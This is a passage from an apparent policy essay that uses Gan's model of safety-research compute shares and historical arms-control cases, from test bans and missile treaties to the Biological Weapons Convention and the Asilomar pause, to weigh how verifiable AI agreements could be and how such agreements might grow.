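Gan's economic model gives a rough idea of what these minimums could achieve. It covers the period from AI that can automate programming to AI that surpasses the best human experts. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, companies put 50% of compute into capabilities research, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. These figures are assumptions, mostly from the AI Futures Project, so the model is useful for comparing rules but not for predicting the danger.

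Safety research builds up knowledge, which reduces the danger at every later stage. Half of the learning in the model happens without any dedicated compute, for example from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. With a share of s%, the speed of learning relative to today's is therefore

½ + ½√(s/5).

Doubling the share of compute from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth, and raising it from 5% to 25% speeds it up by 62%. The fivefold increase is still valuable because the knowledge accumulates. After a year, the danger at any given level of capability is 36% of what it would be with no safety knowledge if the share is 5%, and 19% if the share is 25%.

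But companies that are racing may respond to the rule by doing more capabilities research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. When a rule makes all three spend 25% on safety, the extra knowledge makes speed less dangerous, so they raise capabilities research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. In the table below, the results for a 25% minimum combined with a cap are calculated from Gan's equations.

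| Rule for every company | Capabilities research | Safety research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5% | 18 months | 75% |
| Safety minimum of 25% | 75% | 25% | 16 months | 54% |
| The same, with capabilities research capped at 50% | 50% | 25% | 18 months | 46% |
| Capabilities research capped at 5% | 5% | 5% | 33 months | 40% |
| Cap of 5% and safety minimum of 25% | 5% | 25% | 33 months | 12% |

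The companies' response cancels about a quarter of what the minimum would otherwise have gained. The response is probably too strong, because customers bring in no revenue in the racing model, so the companies stop serving them altogether, which real companies would hesitate to do. Even so, the minimum works much better alongside a cap, since the cap gives safety researchers more months and the minimum lets them learn more in each. The last row uses the same shares as the AI Futures Project's proposal, though the true figure would be higher if published safety work also helped companies build stronger models, as the project expects.

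Timing also matters. If the compute comes from customers and capabilities research continues at 50%, a steady safety share of 14.8% cuts the chance of catastrophe to 58%. Gan finds that using more of that compute early cuts the chance to 51% while customers give up the same amount. Under that schedule, safety starts with more than a third of all compute and falls back to 5% halfway through the rise in capability. The AI Futures Project and ptd would both instead start with a low share and raise it later, partly because auditors need time to learn how to enforce a safety share. Gan's result also assumes that what researchers learn from today's models stays useful for much stronger ones. If it does, a promise that takes effect at 205 points would miss most of the benefit.

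Regulators would also have to commit to a share before they knew how safety research worked. In Gan's tests, this raises risk by at most 0.28 percentage points if safety research doesn't also advance capabilities. If it does, the increase is as much as 5.9 points at the main budget Gan considers, because a regulator who had known about the effect could have set a larger share. The difficulty of telling safety research from capabilities research therefore affects the choice of rule as well as its enforcement.

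The model treats safety research as a single activity, so it doesn't cover how a company divides its safety share. A company could meet a 25% minimum entirely with evaluations, particularly if the same agreement also required it to pass them. In the staffing example, a company that added 30 evaluators to the 80 the rule required would have 110 evaluators and 20 alignment researchers. Its safety value would be about 47, lower than before the rule. The simplest protection would be to exclude tests that an agreement already requires from the minimum, so that a company couldn't count the same work twice.

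## Did narrow, verified arms control agreements grow?

Governments have often signed agreements covering only what they could check and left the rest for later. Examples include the agreements on battleships in 1922, nuclear tests in 1963, long-range missiles in 1972 and military exercises in 1975. Each led to a stronger agreement within about fifteen years. But the limits on battleships, tests and missiles also led governments to compete in areas the limits didn't cover, and today only the ban on nuclear tests still does much to restrain the major powers.

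### Nuclear tests

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. They could detect an explosion in the air from thousands of miles away by its radioactive debris, but an underground test looked much like an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, and the Soviet Union wanted the right to refuse them. According to a United Nations history, the Americans then concluded from new data that earthquakes and explosions were even harder to tell apart than they had thought. In April 1959 they offered instead to ban only tests in the atmosphere, up to a height of 50 kilometres, with no inspections on the ground, but the Soviet Union refused.

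In December 1962, according to an IAEA account, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year. The Americans would not go below seven, and the talks stalled again. In August 1963 the three governments settled for the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which was close to what the Soviet Union had turned down four years earlier. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and each government used its own equipment to monitor the others.

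The table adds up the yearly counts for the three countries in Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

| Period | Tests by the United States, Soviet Union and Britain | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1963 | 591 | 31 |
| 1964–1974 | 610 | 55 |
| 1975–1992 | 589 | 33 |
| Since 1993 | 0 | 0 |

All three stopped testing in the atmosphere, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that fallout then began to approach natural levels. France and China never signed. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980.

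The three signatories carried out more tests underground in the next 11 years than they had in the previous 19. Their earlier average was only 35 tests a year, even leaving out 1959 and 1960, when none of them tested. The treaty's politics probably contributed to the increase, because America's military chiefs had supported it on condition that the government keep up a vigorous programme of underground tests. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, concluded that the treaty "did little to limit the superpower nuclear arms race". He thought it did slow the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries, because testing underground cost much more.

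The next step came 11 years later, in 1974, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismic stations could estimate the size of an explosion, but American experts disagreed about how to convert the readings into explosive power. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts that the treaty then stalled in the Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site. The treaty took effect in 1990, 16 years after it was signed, with new rules for such measurements.

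By then testing was nearly over. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990 and the United States in September 1992, while negotiations on a complete ban did not begin until 1994. For these two countries, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 therefore confirmed a halt that had already happened. It has had some effect on other countries, or has at least coincided with a decline in their testing. Only ten of the 2,056 tests in the tally have taken place since the treaty opened for signature, all by India, Pakistan and North Korea.

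The comprehensive test ban treaty has 188 signatories but has never entered into force, because it still lacks ratification by nine required countries, including Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. A worldwide network of sensors is already running, but on-site inspections can't begin until the treaty is in force. Daryl Kimball, a leading supporter of the treaty, concedes in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that until then, very small explosions at the old test sites might escape detection.

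The dispute over inspections that held up the talks in 1958 has returned, this time over a much smaller explosion. The United States accuses China of a 10-ton explosion in June 2020, which would be 1/15,000 of the 1974 limit. In October 2026 the American mission to the UN called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), France, Britain and the United States have proposed talks on better monitoring. CNN reported that China had suggested reciprocal visits to weapons laboratories, but Chinese officials denied it.

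### Long-range missiles

The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), in May 1972, limited only what satellites could count. It froze the number of launchers for long-range nuclear missiles (silos on land and tubes on submarines) for five years. Each side also promised not to hide its launchers or interfere with the other's satellites. The United States had proposed a similar freeze in 1964 without success. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the change to better satellites, which let each side count the other's launchers without entering its territory.

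Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried. The United States and the Soviet Union were both developing missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target, and in 1970 each proposed a ban that the other was almost bound to refuse. The American version required inspections on Soviet soil. The Soviet version banned production but allowed testing, and the Americans could not check production from outside. Besides the problem of verification, the United States was ahead in the technology and reluctant to give up its lead.

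Over the next two decades the number of missiles changed fairly little, while the two countries' long-range warheads rose from roughly 8,000 to more than 20,000. A limit on AI chips would leave a similar gap, because companies could still compete to get more out of each chip.

Negotiators found a partial solution in SALT II, which they completed in 1979. If a country had ever tested a type of missile with several warheads, the treaty counted every missile of that type as carrying them. Each side could watch the other's test flights, so neither had to see how many warheads a deployed missile actually carried. The Senate never voted on the treaty, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, but both governments said they would observe its limits and broadly did so until 1986.

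On-site inspection came with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which abolished a class of land-based missiles. These missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could easily lose track of them. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the Americans demanded inspections of almost any missile facility at any time. The Soviet Union suspected that the Americans wanted to study its weapons. Coe and Vaynman found that American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because it would have exposed US stealth technology and radar to Soviet inspectors.

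The Americans then asked for close inspection of a single missile factory. A sensor at the exit would show whether a missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The Soviet leadership had concluded that its generals were using military secrecy to hide waste and incompetence. By 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads under agreed counting rules. Inspectors could choose a missile and check how many warheads were on it. START built partly on the INF Treaty, since the agency that the United States had created for INF inspections took on START as well. Moving from counting silos to counting warheads had still taken 19 years.

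The last treaty in the series, New START, was signed in 2010 and allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2021 the two governments extended the treaty for five years, the only extension it allowed, and in 2023 Russia suspended its participation. Even then, the United States never accused Russia of exceeding the limits, according to The Pulse of NH's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of the treaty, said in the same report that the United States could tell from its own intelligence whether Russia was complying with them.

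New START expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the United States had not replied to a Russian offer to keep to the main limits informally. American officials objected that a treaty with one nuclear rival made no sense when China was building up too. Gottemoeller (2026) acknowledged in *New START ends. But a one-year extension could bring many benefits* that critics had also complained for years that New START left out shorter-range nuclear weapons. President Trump wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead.

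In this case, the hope of a stronger agreement helped to end a weaker one that was still working, whereas people usually worry that a weak agreement will displace a stronger one. In August, after six months without limits, the Russian newspaper Kommersant published *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good"), in which a source said the two countries were holding no talks.

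In November Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts first. That may matter, but the leaders announced no steps towards limits. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they also set no timetable, and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply.

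Some sceptics think arms control was a mistake. The American defence think tank NIPP (2026) argues that hostile states won't limit the weapons they need for their political goals, and that Washington tends to overlook violations to keep an agreement alive. The INF Treaty gives this argument some support. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty, but it did not leave until 2019. The argument fits New START less well, because both sides kept to its limits on the weapons they cared about most.

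### Armies in Europe

Unlike the treaties on tests and missiles, which banned or capped something from the start, the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, which 35 states signed, hardly restricted armies at all. States had to give 21 days' notice of any exercise with more than 25,000 troops, so that neighbours wouldn't mistake it for an invasion. On Soviet territory the rule covered only a strip 250 kilometres wide along the border. Governments could invite foreign observers, but nobody had a right to inspect. In 1981, during a political crisis in Poland, the Soviet Union announced a very large exercise nearby without saying how many troops were taking part.

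Meanwhile, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact had been pursuing a more ambitious agreement to cut their forces in central Europe. Talks opened in Vienna in 1973 and ended in 1989 without producing any cuts. The two sides could not agree on how many soldiers the Warsaw Pact had, and a cut is very hard to check without an agreed starting figure.

The modest approach did better, though slowly. In September 1986, at Stockholm, the Helsinki states lowered the threshold for giving notice of military exercises to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks and extended the rules to all of the European Soviet Union. Any state could now demand an inspection, and the host had to accept up to three a year. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987, a few months before the INF Treaty was signed.

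An earlier agreement to announce military exercises led, 15 years later, to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) of November 1990. The treaty limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces and fixed numbers of aircraft, helicopters and other armoured vehicles. Inspectors visited bases and watched the destruction of surplus weapons. By the end of 1995 the parties had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 pieces of equipment, among the largest verified arms cuts in history.

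The treaty then collapsed, although its inspections had worked well. It was based on a balance between two alliances, and one of them, the Warsaw Pact, dissolved in 1991. The parties agreed on a revised version in 1999, but NATO governments refused to ratify it until Russian troops left Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023. The rules on notice of military exercises lasted longer, but they could only give warning. In February 2022 Ukraine used them to demand an explanation for the Russian troops massing on its border, and Russia did not reply.

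### Battleships and cruisers

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington that limited their total battleship tonnage, and agreed to build almost no new battleships for ten years. The treaty provided for no inspectors and didn't need them, because a battleship took years to build, usually in an open yard where spies and journalists could see it. A French representative said it was hard to lay a keel "without the world knowing it".

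The treaty limited cruisers, the next size down, to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but it did not limit how many a country could have. All five navies began building cruisers as large as the rules allowed. Cruisers were not hard to count, unlike underground tests or warheads. Negotiators had left out a limit on their number because the governments disagreed about how many each should have, and a conference in Geneva in 1927 broke down over the same question.

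In London in 1930, Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limit their cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well. France and Italy refused to join that part of the agreement. Extending the limits to these ships had taken eight years, which was quick by the standards of later treaties. But Japan resented its lower quota and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits on fleet size lapsed at the end of 1936.

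The naval treaties also show how much it matters which quantity a treaty limits. Navies could count each other's ships but couldn't weigh them, and several Japanese cruisers were well over the 10,000-ton limit. The British Admiralty had decided that small violations didn't matter because it would notice a large one. That was reasonable for a single ship, but small excesses on many ships could add up to a real advantage.

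### When inspection gives away too much

Between the wars, the same five governments also discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. Inspectors could have checked such limits, as they had in Germany after 1918. Coe and Vaynman found in British cabinet papers that Britain opposed inspection mainly to hide its military weakness. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and its security depended on other countries not finding out. One minister worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". Inspection would also have shown France that Britain's promise to defend it against Germany was nearly worthless. The United States feared that Japanese inspectors would find out how weakly it had defended the Philippines.

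Coe and Vaynman use cases like this to explain why states so rarely agree to limit weapons, even though both sides would save money. Inspectors with enough access could catch nearly any cheating, so fear of cheating, the usual explanation, is not enough. They argue that inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also learn how to defeat the country they are inspecting. Iraq obstructed inspections in the 1990s partly because it believed they would help the United States overthrow Saddam Hussein.

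A deal therefore has to meet two conditions, which a much simpler version of their model, with invented numbers, can illustrate. Let t be the chance that inspectors catch a cheat, which rises as a country opens itself up. Suppose cheating gains the country 6 if nobody notices and costs it 4 if somebody does. It will comply only if

4t ≥ 6(1 − t),

so t has to be at least 0.6. Now suppose that keeping the deal is worth 5 to the country that sends the inspectors, while tearing it up and exploiting the secrets they have learned is worth 10t. That country will keep the deal only if

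10t ≤ 5,

so t can be no more than 0.5. No level of inspection meets both conditions, and both countries go on arming even though a deal would have left them better off.

| Situation | Chance of detection needed | Highest chance that is safe to allow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inspections | 0.6 | 0.5 | No deal |
| Inspections that reveal half as much | 0.6 | 1.0 | Deal with inspectors |
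| Satellites alone catch 60% of cheats | 0.6 | Not relevant | Deal without inspectors |
| Cheating gains only 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Deal just possible |

The sensor at the Soviet missile factory limited what inspections revealed. SALT I and the Washington naval treaty had no inspectors. The last row covers modest agreements, under which cheating brings a smaller advantage. Coe and Vaynman point out that limiting a country to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than limiting it to none, because a few hidden weapons matter far more when the limit is zero. The CTBT has the same problem because it bans explosions of every size.

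Coe and Vaynman also expect trouble where the restricted activity looks like ordinary civilian work or takes place near other secrets. AI development has both features. The same chips can train a dangerous model or serve customers, and a data centre holds trade secrets and possibly military work. Developers would more easily accept an auditor who reports a single fact, such as how much compute went into training, than a rival's engineers with access to the whole building. Coe and Vaynman suggest using a neutral inspector who reports only whether a party is complying, but both sides have to trust that inspector to keep everything else secret. Two American companies could probably find such an inspector, but it would be much harder for the United States and China.

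The historical evidence for the theory is strong in some respects. It comes largely from private correspondence between officials, and the arms races in the three settings Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. The theory explains well why some deals failed and why others left so much out. But it also implies that a deal will follow whenever each side can monitor the other well enough from outside, which isn't always true. Navies could count cruisers in 1922 but took eight more years to limit them. By Gottemoeller's account, the United States could still monitor New START's limits when it let them expire.

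Governments want more from arms control than to save money. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes how the Nixon administration sought both stability and an advantage over the Soviet Union in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. If each side holds out for an advantage, talks can fail even when compliance is easy to check.

### Did verification cause the growth?

At most of the important steps in this history, verification and political relations changed at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which made the treaties stronger. A supporter of modest AI agreements could argue that inspection built confidence, which then led to cuts. But better relations between governments may have both strengthened the treaties and made governments more willing to admit inspectors.

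| Agreement | What had changed in checking | What had changed in politics |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Little for tests in the air | Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 |
| SALT I, 1972 | Much better satellites | Soviet missile forces had caught up, and relations were warmer |
| Stockholm, 1986, and INF, 1987 | Less revealing inspections | Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985 |
| CFE, 1990 | About three years of inspections under the Stockholm rules | Communist governments fell across eastern Europe in 1989 |
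| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | Plans for a worldwide sensor network | The Cold War was over and most testing had stopped |

To separate the two explanations, we need cases in which one factor changed while the other stayed roughly the same. The partial test ban is the clearest case. The United States offered a ban on atmospheric tests without inspections in 1959, and the Soviet Union accepted a similar one in 1963. Detection of such tests had not improved enough to explain the change. The missile crisis, which had brought the two countries close to nuclear war, is a much better explanation. The timing of the treaty apparently depended on politics, even though the difficulty of checking limited which tests it covered.

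In the interwar talks, the same governments negotiated over different weapons in the same period. They limited battleships, which they could count from outside, but failed to limit armies and aircraft, which they couldn't. This suggests that verifiability itself affects what an agreement contains. The evidence isn't conclusive, because governments also had other reasons to treat armies differently. France, for example, would not reduce its army without a guarantee against Germany.

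The CFE negotiations are harder to interpret. After failing for 15 years in Vienna to agree on cuts, governments negotiated far larger ones in 20 months. Gorbachev had announced large cuts in December 1988, and the Soviet Union was losing control of its allies, so a treaty might have followed without any earlier inspections. But the negotiators had inspection rules that had been working for more than two years, which their predecessors in Vienna had lacked. The rules probably sped up the negotiations and made the treaty more detailed, even if they didn't make it possible.

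Good inspections were not enough to produce stronger agreements when relations were poor. Inspectors kept visiting Russian and American missile bases under New START for six years after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, but no stronger treaty followed. The CFE Treaty collapsed despite thousands of successful inspections. Friendly relations could produce large cuts without any inspections. In the autumn of 1991, the American and Soviet presidents announced, a week apart, that they would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, and neither asked to verify the other's withdrawals.

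Arms control does not always require friendly relations, however. War on the Rocks reports that, across a wider set of past agreements, arms control occurred in tense periods as well as calmer ones. One possible reason, according to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, is that rivals may reach agreements when changes at home, such as a new leader or social unrest, make the future uncertain. Gorbachev's rise fits that account, but it fits an explanation based on improving relations just as well.

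Better evidence would come from comparing pairs of rivals whose relations improved by about the same amount, where only some pairs already had working inspections. If inspections matter, the pairs with them should have gone further or moved faster. Negotiation records would also help by showing whether officials who had opposed a limit changed their minds after seeing inspectors at work. The closest thing to such a test is the arrival of satellites, which governments developed for spying, not to make treaties possible. A freeze that had failed in 1964 succeeded in 1972, but the Soviet Union had also built up its missile forces in between, so it had less to lose by stopping.

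Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that the design of inspections matters only once governments are open to a deal. The history mostly supports this, though inspections take years to work out and are much more useful if they are ready when the politics change. That is a good reason to develop audits of AI compute before any government wants to limit it. But the Helsinki states waited 11 years for a Soviet leader who would accept inspectors, and better inspections alone would probably not have shortened the wait.

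## What became of ambitious agreements that nobody could verify?

In 1972 governments agreed to ban biological weapons without inspections, and the Soviet Union signed while beginning a huge expansion of its own programme. In 1991 the American and Soviet presidents promised to withdraw most of their short-range nuclear weapons, also without inspections, and the two countries then removed more warheads than any treaty has. Two shorter pauses, one in nuclear testing and one in genetic engineering, help explain why some such promises held and others didn't.

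### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. Britain's original draft also banned research for that purpose and included some verification, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both. A government that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action against itself.

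The United States gave up little by signing the Biological Weapons Convention, because President Nixon had ended its offensive programme in 1969. Soviet leaders saw a chance to get ahead. In 1971 a group of prominent Soviet biologists had told the Communist Party that genetic engineering could produce better weapons, partly because they wanted money for their neglected field. The resulting programme was by far the largest any country has undertaken, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

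Much of the Soviet biological weapons program operated under Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian drug enterprise. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* describes 47 non-military facilities and five military ones. Their scientists studied about 50 diseases, made weapons from about a dozen, and tried to make plague resistant to Western antibiotics. By 1987 the factories could have produced 200 kg of dried anthrax or plague bacteria a week. The size of the workforce is uncertain. Kenneth Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, put it at about 70,000, while the Federation of American Scientists' *Biological Weapons* gives a range of 25,000 to 32,000.

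The Soviet authorities kept this secret by telling most people very little. At one virology institute, only 30 of the 4,200 employees were cleared to know that the work was for offensive weapons. Officials told scientists at the military institutes that the United States was breaking the treaty too. The scientists could not check this false claim, so the lack of inspections helped managers justify the programme at home as well as hide it abroad.

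Outsiders got one strong hint in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States demanded an explanation, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, 17 years after the treaty was signed. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed and ordered an end to it. British and American experts visited some of the civilian sites, but the Russian military never opened its own main institutes to them. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the US government still accuses Russia of running an offensive programme that has "continued and evolved" from the Soviet one. Russia denies this, and the US government keeps part of its evidence in the secret annexes to the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence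 to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025).

Governments spent the 1990s trying to add the verification that the original negotiators had left out. Under a draft protocol, countries would have declared their most relevant laboratories and accepted visits to them. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats but would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. Scientists can use much the same equipment to make vaccines and weapons, so inspectors must see a great deal to tell which a laboratory is making. Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict between detection and secrecy in other arms talks.

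A new working group began in 2022 and has to report to a conference in 2027. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) recorded that the group failed to adopt a report in December 2025. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reported that by the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5% of a new draft. But on verification they were only settling what a further group should discuss, and any government could still reject the whole package. As the last scheduled session opened on 7 December, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told delegates that the treaty still provided no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Governments signed the strong promise first and left the checks for later, and 54 years on they have still not added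 them.

Defenders of the convention say it created a lasting norm. Richard Guthrie, who writes for CBW Events, argues that the treaty played a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people feared. The treaty now has 189 member states. The Soviet Union went to great trouble to hide its programme, which suggests that it expected consequences if other countries found out. The treaty also gave Britain and the United States a legal basis for their protests after Pasechnik defected.

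Armies had reasons apart from any treaty to avoid biological weapons, which act slowly and can infect the side that uses them. The United States had given them up before the Biological Weapons Convention existed. Iraq, which had signed but not yet ratified the convention, produced anthrax and botulinum toxin before the 1991 Gulf War. The ban probably discouraged governments that were only mildly interested, though nobody can say how many, and it failed to stop some of the most determined ones.

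### The pause in nuclear testing

In the autumn of 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated the ban that became the 1963 treaty. The pause covered even underground tests, which were hard to identify, but it did not cover preparations for new tests. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. Khrushchev said that the Soviet Union would not test unless the West did.

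American officials worried that the Soviet Union was testing in secret, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official history. The list of tests that Russia published in the 1990s shows none during the pause in testing. The Americans had carried out several dozen secret experiments at Los Alamos in which the nuclear reaction released less energy than a pound of explosive. They had decided that these didn't count as tests, and there was no inspector who might have disagreed.

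The Soviet Union ended the pause openly, announcing on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing and doing so two days later. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* counts 31 Soviet tests over the next three months, while the Arms Control Association lists 59 for the year. One of them was the largest explosion people have ever set off. Engineers need months to prepare a series of that size, so the Soviet Union had been getting ready while the pause was still in force.

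The Soviet Union's main gain was therefore a head start. The United States carried out a small underground test on 15 September but did not resume testing in the atmosphere until April 1962. American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union's most urgent aim was to develop defences against missiles, and that it also wanted warheads that were more powerful for their weight, according to the Office of the Historian's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate* (1961). In their fuller assessment, the Office of the Historian's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961), the agencies added that Soviet leaders had probably expected the Americans to resume first and take the blame. Instead, the Soviet Union resumed first, and the White House (1961) accused it of "atomic blackmail".

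The Americans lost several months but kept their lead. They had carried out more than twice as many tests as the Soviet Union before the testing pause, and in 1962 they carried out 96 tests while the Soviet Union carried out 79. The rest of the world benefited from almost three years with very little new fallout.

The way the pause ended made American officials less willing to accept another like it. The Office of the Historian's *October 1961* records that Glenn Seaborg, who ran the US Atomic Energy Commission, opposed another "uncontrolled moratorium" that month. Early the next year Kennedy was demanding an inspection system that would detect preparations as well as tests, according to TIME's *The Atom Decision to Test*. He dropped that demand in the 1963 treaty.

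Secret cheating therefore did not destroy the pause. The pause had been weak from the start because the organisations that built the weapons kept pressing to resume testing, as Project Syndicate's *Nuclear Lessons Unlearned* recounts. American voters also favoured testing, by two to one in a Gallup poll in July 1961, before the Soviet announcement.

### Short-range nuclear weapons

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and cut its stock of nuclear bombs for aircraft by about two-thirds. Mikhail Gorbachev matched most of this eight days later. By comparison, negotiators had needed nine years to complete the START treaty, which the two countries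 signed in July 1991. Boris Yeltsin confirmed the Soviet pledges early in 1992 and deepened the cut in air-launched weapons. The pledges became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, explain why the pledges moved so much faster. Small teams wrote them, the Senate did not have to vote, and nobody had to design inspections. More importantly, both governments wanted to act quickly. The Soviet Union was breaking up after a failed coup in August, and both governments feared that someone would seize warheads stored in its outlying republics. An armed group in Azerbaijan had already tried. Both governments also wanted to save money. American military chiefs had proposed deeper cuts in naval weapons than Bush announced.

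The United States fulfilled its pledges in 2003, five years late. In 2004 Russia reported that it had cut the Soviet stockpile by 75%, and a Russian general later said that the pledges had required only 64%. Sokov and Potter point out that these percentages mean little, because Russia never said how many weapons it had started with. If an unofficial estimate of almost 22,000 is right, about 5,000 remained after the cut. Sokov and Potter still conclude that the two countries together removed at least 25,000 tactical weapons and dismantled most of them.

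The pledges were also ambiguous. Both sides had promised to move some naval warheads to "central storage". The Americans took this to mean places far from the ships that could carry them, while Russia took it to mean any store run by the defence ministry's nuclear department, including some at naval bases. Treaty negotiators would probably have noticed the difference. In late 2004 Russia declared that it was no longer bound by the pledges, yet it apparently finished the cuts, and in 2018 it said that the pledges remained "fully relevant". Meanwhile it had introduced new missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, which makes its remaining forces even harder to assess.

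Gorbachev had also proposed talks on a binding treaty with verification. The United States wasn't ready, and the Soviet Union soon dissolved. No treaty has limited these weapons since. Sokov and Potter describe the choice as one between speed and durability, and still judge the pledges a success. That seems right for 1991, because a few years spent designing inspections would have left thousands of warheads in a collapsing country.

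Later attempts to copy the method did badly. In 2001 President George W. Bush offered to cut long-range weapons by two-thirds without a formal agreement, but Vladimir Putin insisted on a treaty and got a very short one. In 2013 Barack Obama suggested a joint declaration to lower the New START limit by about a third. Russia refused to go lower unless the talks also covered missile defence and long-range conventional weapons. Informal pledges let governments act quickly when they already wanted cuts, but they did not make Russia more willing to cut.

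### The pause in genetic engineering

In July 1974 the American biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new genes for toxins or for resistance to antibiotics. The second would insert DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. Researchers had only recently learned to make recombinant DNA, which joins DNA from different species, and nobody knew whether the altered bacteria could spread disease.

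By Berg's later account, scientists everywhere observed the pause. It lasted seven months, until about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced it with precautions graded by risk. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued detailed guidelines in 1976.

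A biologist had little to gain from breaking the pause in secret. Scientists build their careers on published results, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the violation. Journals could reject the paper, and public funders could stop the grant. The scientists would also have been the first infected if the fears were justified.

The pause also required little of researchers. It left most research alone, and the organisers were already planning the meeting that would replace it. Only a few laboratories had the materials for the experiments it covered. Stanley Cohen of Stanford, who had helped to develop an important plasmid (a ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria), made other researchers promise not to use it for the most worrying experiments or pass it on.

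The incentives changed once the research became valuable. In 1977 a team in San Francisco was racing a group at Harvard to copy the rat gene for insulin, and success promised both prestige and money. The San Francisco team used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet approved. It later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved plasmid. A reporter at the journal *Science* exposed the breach that autumn. The breach happened under written guidelines that were formally stricter than the voluntary pause had been.

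The pause also depended on scientists who worked openly. Soviet researchers attended the Asilomar meeting while Biopreparat was preparing to use the same techniques to develop weapons.

### What made the difference

| | Biological weapons | Nuclear testing pause | Short-range nuclear weapons | Genetic engineering pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from secret cheating | Large, in Soviet eyes | Small from tiny tests, large from preparing to resume | Small, since both kept many other weapons | Very small |
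| Number of parties | Dozens at first, now 189 | Three | Two | Perhaps a few dozen capable laboratories |
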